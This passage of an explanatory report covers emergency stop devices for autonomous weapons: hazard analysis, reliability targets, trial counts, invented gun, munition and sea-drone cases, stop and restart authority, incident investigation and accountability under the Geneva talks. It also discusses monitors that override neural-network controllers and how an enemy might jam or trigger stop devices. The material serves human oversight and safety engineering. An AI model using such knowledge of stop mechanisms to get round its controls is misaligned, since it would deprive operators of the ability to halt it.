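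| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The block on the fuze lifts when the link returns, although the munition is still diving |

The same questions apply to the command that restarts the weapon. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the dangerous command took the Patriot launchers off standby. Someone might have found the problem before the war by asking what that command would do while the battery was in automatic mode.

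Analysts have used the method on drones and AI. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) applies it to an unmanned reconnaissance flight, where a turn that lasts too long can stall the aircraft. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found several unsafe variants of each command it examined. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that a correct command can still lead to a bad outcome if the system carries it out wrongly or doesn't respond. Testing a stop command therefore means checking both the command and the weapon's behaviour after it.

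The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson (2003) also judged an STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree. But Leveson developed the method, so comparisons by people with no stake in it would be more convincing. STPA is designed to consider the worst case without estimating how likely it is. A buyer therefore needs STPA to list the dangerous behaviours and fault trees to work out how often the hardware will fail to stop them.

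### Setting the safe state and the time limit

A munition's safe state changes during a mission. On the launcher, the munition is safe when its fuze is locked and its motor can't start. In transit, the safe state may be a return to a recovery field with the fuze still locked. Once the munition is diving, the best available option may be to disable the fuze and let it crash short of the target. After landing, the explosive should be impossible to set off by the normal means. A device that can produce only one of these states covers only one phase, so the buyer needs another device for the rest.

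For a weapon that does harm steadily, the longest acceptable stopping time follows from the harm the buyer will tolerate:

longest stopping time = tolerable harm ÷ rate of harm

For a weapon that strikes once, the time limit for deactivation runs from the first visible sign of a mistake to the last moment at which the weapon can still be made to miss. For guns, buyers dislike specifying a tolerable number of stray rounds, but if they don't, they are accepting however many the gun fires before the device works.

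Tests have to measure slow responses as well as typical ones. If operators take a median of four seconds to stop the weapon, half of all stops take longer. A sensible test would use the time within which 95 or 99 per cent of stops are complete, and count every later stop as a failure on demand.

### From risk to a required reliability

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment. Ladkin (2008) notes that Britain's safety regulator uses it to judge whether a system's owner has reduced risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains that requirements under the standard cover both what a safety function has to do and how likely it must be to do it. For example, "the gun stops when the barrel leaves its arc" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how likely the gun must be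 to stop.

For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, the required figure comes from a simple division, which appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

acceptable chance of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ rate of demands

Suppose that once every two years a gun does something dangerous that only its stop device can end, and that the buyer will tolerate one resulting accident per gun in 1,000 years. The device may then fail in 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of demands, or once in 500. The standard sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels, which Iddir, a risk engineer, describes as order-of-magnitude bands:

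| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Factor by which the device reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The gun needs a level 2 device. Meeting the numerical target for level 2 isn't enough, because the standard also has rules for the development process and the design. A chart from the electronics supplier Prelectronics shows that these rules favour simple parts. A single simple device can qualify for level 2 if 60 to 90 per cent of its failures are harmless or detected by the device itself, but a single microprocessor-based device with the same percentage can qualify only for level 1.

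The chance of failure also depends on how often somebody tests the device, because a fault can stay hidden until then. On average, a hidden fault has existed for half the interval between tests:

average chance of failure ≈ yearly rate of hidden faults × years between tests ÷ 2

If 1.6 per cent of the safety timers in stored munitions fail unnoticed each year and technicians test them yearly, an average of 0.8 per cent are faulty, which is within safety integrity level 2. The workshop slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also consider tests that miss some faults. Suppose each test finds only nine faults in ten and the munitions stay in storage for ten years. The faults that the tests find contribute 0.72 per cent to the average, and the faults they miss contribute 0.8 per cent. The average rises to about 1.5 per cent, which puts the same timers in level 1.

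### Why combat strains the standard

Chemical plants run for decades, so an engineer can usually estimate how often the pressure will rise too high, but an army has no such record to show how often a new weapon will choose a wrong target in a future war. Suppose the gun in the example meets 50 dangerous situations a year in wartime instead of one every two years. With the same device, the expected accident rate per gun rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 10 years, or ten accidents a year for an army with 100 such guns. At that rate of demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead of the chance of failure on demand.

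The calculation also covers only random hardware failures, so it does not account for an enemy who searches for the conditions in which the device fails. It does not give software a failure rate either. The US military's system safety standard, as quoted in other slides from the NDIA, similarly requires software assessments to consider how much control the software has over the hardware, because severity and probability are not enough. Target-selection software that acts without approval is therefore subject to the strictest scrutiny, however well it scores in tests.

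Predictions can be badly wrong even in peacetime. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one incident, the battery failure also shut down the unit powering the valves that should have directed smoke away from the cabin. A buyer should therefore reject a device whose calculated figure misses the target, and require one that meets it to pass tests in rain, dust and jamming as well.

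The standard is still worth using because it requires the buyer to state a tolerable accident rate and the supplier to explain how the device meets it. Without it, many weapon programmes describe the requirement only with a word such as "reliable".

### How many false stops are acceptable?

A limit on false stops should cover both how often the weapon stops and how long it stays stopped. If a gun stops wrongly once a month and a soldier can release the lockout in ten minutes, the base loses two hours of protection a year. If only the manufacturer's technician can release it, and takes a day to arrive, the base loses 12 days. Making resets quicker may save more protection than making the device less sensitive, and it doesn't make the device more likely to miss a real fault.

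A munition that destroys itself can't be reset, so its limit on false stops is a share of flights. The threshold for stopping helps to set that limit. Where a wrong strike would be much worse than a lost munition, the buyer should accept more false stops. Testers have to measure both false stops and failures to stop, because a device that stopped the weapon in every trial might stop it whatever happens.

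### Checking independence, lost links and security

To check that the device is independent, testers can freeze the weapon's main computer, cut its power and load a different version of its software. The device should work each time. Some designs put a simpler monitoring program between a neural network and the controls, where it can override the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines this arrangement, known as run-time assurance. The four STPA questions also apply to the override, because it is a command and could steer a working drone into a wall if given at the wrong moment.

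Testers should then cut the link in every phase of the mission, for a second, for a minute and for the rest of the flight. They need to record what the weapon does when the link fails and when it returns. A weapon that resumes an attack after ten minutes without a link may hit a school bus that is now where the target was.

To test the device's security, people who didn't design it should try to trigger it without authority and to block a genuine command. If they fail, that shows only that this team couldn't do it with the time and skill it had. The buyer also needs to know whether the supplier can change the device's software after delivery.

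### How many trials are enough?

If every trial succeeds, a short formula gives the number needed to support a claim about reliability:

trials = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The formula is based on the chance that an unreliable device passes every trial by luck. If a device works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of 29 successes in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. After 29 straight successes, a buyer can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the device is more than 90 per cent reliable. The last column gives the number of trials needed if the device fails once.

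| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each extra nine of required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of tests needed by about ten. The buyer also has to set that number in advance, because a supplier who keeps testing until a good run turns up, and reports only that run, has not shown that the device is reliable.

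A relay can be tested 2,995 times in about two days at one trial a minute, but a person is much harder to test. Puscas points out that an interface is only an effective means of control if operators can use it easily and are trained to do so, so ordinary crews have to take part in the tests. An operator who has just stopped one faulty weapon is alert for the next, so for a fair result each surprise fault should come late in a quiet watch. With one fault per four-hour watch, the 299 trials needed to show that the complete chain of person, link and device works 99 per cent of the time would take 1,196 hours, or 50 days around the clock, and few buyers will ever run them.

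The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. Repeating one scenario 299 times in the same field on a sunny day is closer to a single test. Suppose ice on the antenna stops the device from working, and that this happens in 5 per cent of real emergencies but in none of the trials. If the device works 99.9 per cent of the time otherwise, it could succeed in all 2,995 trials, but its real reliability would be 0.95 × 0.999, or about 95 per cent.

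New software raises the same problem, because the trials tested the old version. If the supplier updates the weapon every month, repeating 299 trials after each update means 3,588 trials a year. A separate hardware stop avoids most of this repetition, but testers still have to check that the updated weapon behaves safely once it has stopped. Enemy interference is harder to sample, because enemies choose their conditions after studying the device and may use a technique that didn't exist during testing.

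Some failures happen in scenarios that nobody thought to test. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they would if a thief towed them. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars once the ferry moved, so tow trucks had to clear the decks. More towing trials would not have revealed the problem, but asking when else a parked car moves might have.

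### Three weapons, three answers

The following weapons and figures are invented. They show how the same steps lead to different devices.

A fixed gun protects an air base against small drones. It fires ten rounds a second, and a public road runs behind it. The worst thing it could do is swing towards the road while firing. The buyer will accept at most five stray rounds, so the gun must be stopped within half a second. A person needs 3.5 seconds to notice and decide, so a stop commanded by a person would come too late. Metal blocks that limit the barrel's movement would qualify, as would an independent sensor that cuts the firing circuit within 0.4 seconds. The sensor may fail at most once in 500 demands, as worked out above. Showing this takes 1,497 trials without a failure, or about 25 hours at one a minute with an unloaded gun.

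If a friendly helicopter is inside the permitted arc, the sensor won't react, because the barrel is pointing in a permitted direction. A stop that takes four seconds would come 40 rounds too late. Since no device meets the limit, the buyer has to restrict how the gun is used. The crew must block firing before any friendly aircraft enters the sector, and other weapons must cover the sector while the gun is blocked.

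A loitering munition searches for military lorries for 40 minutes, 60 kilometres beyond the reach of any radio. Area and time limits can keep it from wandering. On landing, a self-destruct device can destroy the explosive, and a battery that runs out can disable the munition if that device fails. None of these measures prevents a wrong attack within the permitted area and time. At the traffic and error rate of the earlier lorry example, the munition meets four civilian lorries per flight, mistakes one in 50 for a target, and so attacks a civilian lorry on nearly 8 per cent of flights.

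The buyer should therefore reject it for this mission. To stay within a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 flights, the munition must meet a civilian lorry on no more than one flight in 20, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Civilian lorries might be that rare on a closed military road that scouts have watched for days, but hardly on a road near a town. A relay aircraft could carry a stop command to the munition, but the enemy could jam it or shoot it down.

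The self-destruct device is expensive to test. At $50,000 per munition, 299 test flights cost about $15 million and 2,995 cost about $150 million. A realistic programme might trigger the device thousands of times on a bench and fly 29 complete munitions, though the flights alone would support a claim of only 90 per cent reliability. Such devices have performed much worse in war than in tests, so commanders should plan for more duds than the bench results suggest.

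Twelve explosive sea drones guard the approaches to a harbour that ferries also use. They attack by ramming at 15 metres per second and begin their final run 600 metres from the target, so the operator has 40 seconds to stop a faulty boat. One operator who checks each boat for three seconds may take 36 seconds to reach the faulty one and about four more to stop it, which leaves no time for the boat to turn. With two operators watching six boats each, the worst case falls to 22 seconds, and the boat still has 270 metres to turn away.

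The boats share a picture of the area, so one wrong identification could send all 12 at the same ferry. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US system safety standard, includes a separate task for hazards that arise between systems, such as this one. The operators need a stop for each boat and one that disarms the whole group. Leveson and Thomas see an advantage in letting several operators abort without going through a chain of command, but warn that each may assume another will do it. In testing, 25 stops on each boat add up to 300 trials of the individual stop. A group command to all 12 counts as one trial, because the boats all depend on the same transmitter.

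| Device | Fixed gun | Loitering munition | Sea drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded stop | Use a cable. Reject radio, which an enemy could reach more easily and a fixed gun doesn't need | Reject: no signal arrives | Use, for each boat and for the group |
| Cutting all power | Reject except for maintenance: the radar goes dark in an attack | Reject: the munition glides on with a live fuze | Reject: the boats drift into the ferries' path |
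| Block on firing or fuze | Use, when the barrel leaves its arc | Use, at the edge of the area and the end of the time | Use, on command or when the link fails |
| Area limit | Use, as metal blocks | Use, with two sources of position | Use, well short of the ferry berths |
| Time limit | Reject: the gun is on guard day and night | Use, with its own clock and battery | Reject as the main stop: a boat can hit a ferry within a minute |
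| Response to a lost link | Use: block firing if two separate cables fail | Reject: it would end every mission at once | Use: disarm and hold position |
| Self-destruction | Reject: the gun's own crew is nearby | Use, over empty ground | Reject: ships and their crews are nearby |

With these choices, an enemy can disarm the sea drones by jamming signals in the harbour, so the navy needs another defence there. A navy facing an invasion, with the ferries in port, could reasonably choose differently.

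### Putting the requirements into a contract

A requirement missing from the contract is expensive to add later. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), want armed forces to write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. The clause "The gun shall have an appropriate kill switch" meets none of these criteria. A better clause would require the firing circuit to open within 0.4 seconds of the barrel leaving its arc, and the supplier to demonstrate 1,497 successes in a row in front of the buyer's testers.

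The buyer's own testers matter because a supplier has an interest in the result. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need an independent capacity to check suppliers' claims, through their own experts or outside evaluators they trust. Such checks are harder for machine learning than for ordinary hardware. An aircraft part responds the same way under the same conditions, so engineers can measure and reproduce its behaviour. Tests of a learning system only partly show how it performs and fails, and engineers often can't explain the failures.

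Speed makes the problem worse. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary inquiry that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. The 50 days of operator trials could then outlast the software they were testing. Goussac and Boulanin describe how three countries have tried to buy faster:

- Ukraine lets military units order directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public.
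- The United States set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Its policies call for rigorous testing and for standard contract terms on independent evaluation. How officials apply them on such a schedule is unclear.
- Britain now allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. It fields a basic version first and improves it in use. In November 2025 it began a pilot scheme that tests AI models against common military benchmarks for reliability and security.

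Fielding a basic version of a weapon first is risky if the emergency stop is added only later. A contract could let the supplier improve navigation or target recognition in stages but require a complete and tested stop in the first version. It could also require a new test whenever a change affects what the weapon does after a stop. These requirements would slow the supplier only a little, because a separate stop device rarely needs to change.

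Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including test methods and acceptable error rates, but leave each state to set the figures. Their evidence comes from public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so it shows more about what governments have promised than about what they do when a delivery is late. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how states apply their commitments in the faster procedures.

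States that import weapons have less bargaining power and often no test range. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that a state can import dependency along with military AI, and asks buyers to consider, before they sign, whether a system can be audited and securely decommissioned. For a stop device, the contract should give the buyer control of the codes, the right to inspect, and a way to erase the codes from weapons it scraps.

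Importers could also share the cost of testing. If five countries each fly 60 munitions without a failure, each can claim a reliability of only about 95 per cent. Together they have 300 flights, enough to claim 99 per cent, provided they all bought the same version and tested it under the conditions they expect to use it in.

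## Who may use the device, and what should happen afterwards?

Anyone in the crew who sees a weapon going wrong should usually be able to stop it, but only a named officer who knows why it stopped should restart it. Artillery units, aircraft carriers and factories already work roughly this way, because a needless stop usually does them little harm. A weapon that is protecting people from an attack needs a narrower rule. After any stop, the crew has to save the weapon's records, which a power cut or a self-destruct charge can erase.

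### Who may stop the weapon

In US artillery units, anyone who sees a danger can call "check firing", and the guns stop. Aircraft carriers have a similar rule. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in a 1987 study that even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without first asking a superior, and sometimes had a duty to suspend them.

If an operator needs five seconds to reach a commander and get permission to deactivate a gun firing 10 rounds a second, the gun will fire 50 more rounds in that time.

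Several people are also more likely than one to notice a fault. Suppose three crew members each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting it in time. If any of them may act, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If two particular people have to agree, it falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The advantage of letting anyone act is smaller in practice, because people looking at the same display tend to miss the same things. Letting anyone act also increases false stops. If each person would wrongly stop the gun on one watch in 100, three people would do so on about three.

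That is acceptable for a munition near a town but perhaps not for a ship's gun during a missile attack. The captain could let anyone block a single doubtful engagement, but let only the officer in charge of the ship's defence shut down the whole gun. The crew has to know before the attack which rule applies.

Sometimes people outside the crew see the mistake first, such as a patrol watching a munition circle over refugees. Giving every patrol a stop code would give an enemy many chances to capture one. It is safer for the patrol to radio a code word to the operator, as long as the operator has orders to stop the munition before asking questions.

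### Who may restart it

Under US workplace rules, each worker repairing a machine normally puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and the machine can't start until the last worker has removed theirs. A weapon's lockout could require two keys, one held by the technician who has checked the fault and one by the officer who authorises the restart. Requiring two people for a restart makes sense because the weapon stays in its safe state while they confer.

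After a restart, the weapon should require a person to approve each attack. Hawley says the Patriot launchers near Karbala instead came back straight into automatic mode.

A crew under attack can't wait for an investigation, so the local commander needs an emergency release for the lockout, preferably one that expires after an hour and records who used it and why. Without one, crews will probably find their own way around the lockout and may leave it bypassed after the attack.

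### Protecting people who stop a weapon in good faith

A soldier who expects punishment for a false stop will wait too long. For the munition near the town, a false stop counted as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 9, so the threshold for stopping was a 10 per cent chance of a fault. Suppose the soldier supervising it also fears a punishment that feels like a further loss of 5, but expects none for doing nothing. The soldier's own threshold then rises to (1 + 5) ÷ (1 + 5 + 9), or 40 per cent.

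Rochlin and his colleagues found that on aircraft carriers, sailors who suspended flights by mistake were not penalised, and those who were right were often praised in public. Civil aviation also protects people who report their own errors. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

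A similar rule for weapons could protect anyone who honestly believed there was a danger, given what they could see at the time, and who reported the stop immediately. It would not cover sabotage. Commanders would still need the power to retrain or move a soldier who keeps stopping weapons that are working properly, though the soldier may well see that as punishment. This protection is harder to maintain in war, when a false stop may have led to other soldiers' deaths.

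### Drills and handovers

A drill should use the real control and continue through confirmation and lockout. In some drills, the right decision should be to leave the weapon alone, or the crew will learn to press the button at every alarm. Drills on a working gun leave the base with less protection for a few minutes, so another gun may have to cover. A simulator avoids that problem but can't show whether the button on the actual gun has jammed.

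Shift changes are a known safety risk in industry. In 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know and started the pump. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. A weapon's supervisor could similarly take over without learning that technicians had disconnected its emergency stop.

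The outgoing supervisor should tell the incoming one the weapon's mode, its limits, and about any friendly traffic nearby, munitions in flight or safeguards that aren't working. Pilots avoid confusion about who is flying by announcing the transfer aloud, and the outgoing pilot keeps hold of the controls until the other confirms. Supervisors can do the same, and should postpone the handover if a munition is about to select a target. With three shifts a day, a five-minute overlap at each change adds 15 minutes of staff time daily.

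### How often to test the device

Engineers write the earlier formula for hidden faults as λT/2, where λ is the yearly fault rate and T is the number of years between tests. At a rate of 0.02 a year, yearly tests give 0.01 and half-yearly tests give 0.005. Dust and salt can raise the rate, and at 0.08 a year the crew has to test every three months to get back to 0.01.

More testing is not always better. Suppose each test puts the stop out of action for two hours while the weapon stays live:

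| Tests | Hidden faults | Time out of action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| Half-yearly | 0.50% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| Monthly | 0.08% | 0.27% | 0.36% |
| Weekly | 0.02% | 1.19% | 1.21% |

With these figures, the best interval is about eight weeks, which gives a total of 0.30 per cent. Weekly tests are worse than yearly ones. The crew can avoid the problem by switching the weapon off during each test, but that leaves whatever it protects without cover for two hours.

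Technicians may also leave the stop disconnected after a test. If this happens once in 500 tests, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the stop won't work when needed, however often they test, so somebody else should check their work. When a test shows that the stop doesn't work, the weapon may have been operating without it since the last test it passed. The unit should report that as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

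### The steps after an incident

Suppose the gun guarding an air base fires towards the public road and hits a lorry.

1. Somebody stops the gun.
2. The crew confirms that it has stopped, using something other than the gun's own status light. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light went out when the controls told a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it.
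3. An officer applies the lockout and checks that nobody can restart the gun remotely.
4. Rescuers reach the injured driver, approaching from outside the gun's arc if they can.
5. Specialists deal with unexploded shells on the road and any round left in the hot barrel, which could still go off. They photograph each item before moving it, if that is safe.
6. Technicians copy the gun's logs, the operator's screen recording and the radio traffic. Witnesses write separate statements before they discuss what happened.
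7. A senior commander decides whether to halt every gun with the same software.
8. Investigators look for the cause, including anything in the staffing, orders or maintenance that made the accident more likely.
9. Engineers correct the fault.
10. Testers repeat the original failure and check that the correction has not created another.
11. The authorised officer releases the lockout in writing.

Some steps overlap. One person can protect the logs while others help the driver, and the commander may have to decide about the other guns within minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

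### Halting every weapon with the same software

Waiting for proof that machines share a fault can be disastrous. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. The US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed, killing 157. The regulator then grounded the fleet for 20 months.

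Airlines could use other aircraft, but an army that halts all its missile defences at once may invite an attack. After the Lohatla accident, South Africa could stop firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns because it was at peace. In a war, a commander could halt the loitering munitions immediately, since other weapons can usually attack lorries, and keep the missile defences running with a person approving each launch. If missiles come too fast for that, the commander has to weigh the risk of another wrong attack against the risk of leaving troops undefended. The army should keep the halt secret for as long as the enemy could exploit it.

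### How a stop can destroy the evidence

Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, which may hold the weapon's last sensor data and its list of possible targets. Self-destruction can also destroy the permanent storage. In either case, investigators may never find out whether the weapon misidentified a bus as a tank or correctly followed a bad instruction.

Leaving the power on can also erase evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the jet landed safely, so it recorded over the accident. Evidence can also be lost when recorders stop too early. In December 2024 both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea.

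A weapon's recorder therefore needs its own battery and should keep new data from overwriting the minutes before and after a stop. It should store the sensor data, the software's classifications, the software version and every command with its time. Investigators can then run the same data through the same software to see whether it makes the same mistake, though with a learning system they may still not know why. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card.

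Building a recorder that survives the crash is harder. Airliner recorders have to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour of fire at 1,100°C. Such a recorder weighs several kilograms, which is too much for many small munitions. If one lands intact behind enemy lines, the enemy could also learn how the weapon works. The manufacturer can encrypt the data, or the munition can transmit a short summary before it destroys itself. If the munition has no communications link, the launcher's copy of the mission settings may be the only record.

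### Investigations in the Geneva text

Under the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. Because these mechanisms are internal, each state would investigate itself. The duty probably wouldn't cover Lohatla, because a gun accidentally killing its own side's soldiers is not normally a violation. It also might not apply when deactivating a weapon prevented a wrong attack.

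UNIDIR's wider category of "failure" would suit a reporting rule better. It covers any loss of intended function, including cases in which the weapon still works but behaves differently. UNIDIR calls a failure an accident only if it causes unintended harm to people. A unit that reported every failure could also learn from those that harmed nobody.

The final text of September 2026 probably kept a shorter provision on investigations, but what it says is uncertain. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair had cut paragraph 46 of the revised draft to "the essence that is needed, without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He did not name the paragraph's subject, but its place near the end of the draft suggests that it covered investigations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list investigations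 among the provisions the final version lost.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that paragraph 39(c) of the July draft still required explainability and traceability, which broadly means being able to reconstruct what a system did. On 3 September the chair said that some delegations did not accept the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed legal language, and he tried to keep them by adding clarifications. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains neither requirement. A state could therefore follow the text, which isn't binding, and still buy a weapon with no recorder, although its investigators would then have little to examine.

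### How far aviation is a model

Under international civil aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and it does not assign blame. Witnesses are more likely to admit mistakes if their words won't be used to punish them. After a serious military accident, the US Air Force can hold a safety investigation, in which it promises some witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation to gather evidence for courts and discipline. Armed forces could use the same arrangement for autonomous weapons.

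Military investigators can't copy everything that civil air accident investigators do. Civil investigators publish their findings so that every airline can learn from them, but an enemy might learn from a full report on a weapon how to trigger the same fault. The wreckage may also lie in enemy territory, and key witnesses may die before anyone interviews them. Publishing a summary and giving a secret report to every country that uses the weapon would preserve some of the benefit, but outsiders would still have to trust a military that has reasons to hide its mistakes.

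### Who answers when nobody used the stop?

If an operator recognises that a munition is diving at a bus, has a working stop and chooses not to use it, the case against them is strong. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to act against breaches that result from failing to carry out a duty, and cancelling an unlawful attack is such a duty. Whether the failure is also a war crime depends on the court and on proof of what the operator knew and intended.

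If the operator was watching 20 drones and never saw the bus, they had no realistic chance to use the stop. More of the responsibility then falls on the commander who set the staffing. If the stop failed because someone had cancelled its tests, investigators should look at whoever made that decision.

Criminal law fits these cases poorly. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be held responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But a machine can't commit a crime, and an operator's honest mistake usually isn't one, so there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for. Military discipline is more flexible, because it can punish neglect of duty.

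The December draft says that responsibility can't pass to machines and asks states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. A state that provided none of these would have a weak case for blaming its operator. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further, arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument is persuasive for the operator, who shouldn't be blamed for something they couldn't influence, but less so for the state, which chose to buy and use the weapon and can compensate victims whether or not anyone committed a crime. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability.

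Blame also has limits as a safety measure. UNIDIR points out that complex systems have accidents even when strong accountability procedures exist. Operators who fear prosecution every time they fail to stop a faulty weapon may begin deactivating weapons that are working properly.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge an operator fairly, as the dispute over the Patriot director's reprimand showed. Investigators could show 20 other trained operators the recorded data, mixed in with routine missions so that they don't expect a fault. If 17 of them also let the attack continue, the display or the training is a more likely cause than the operator on duty.
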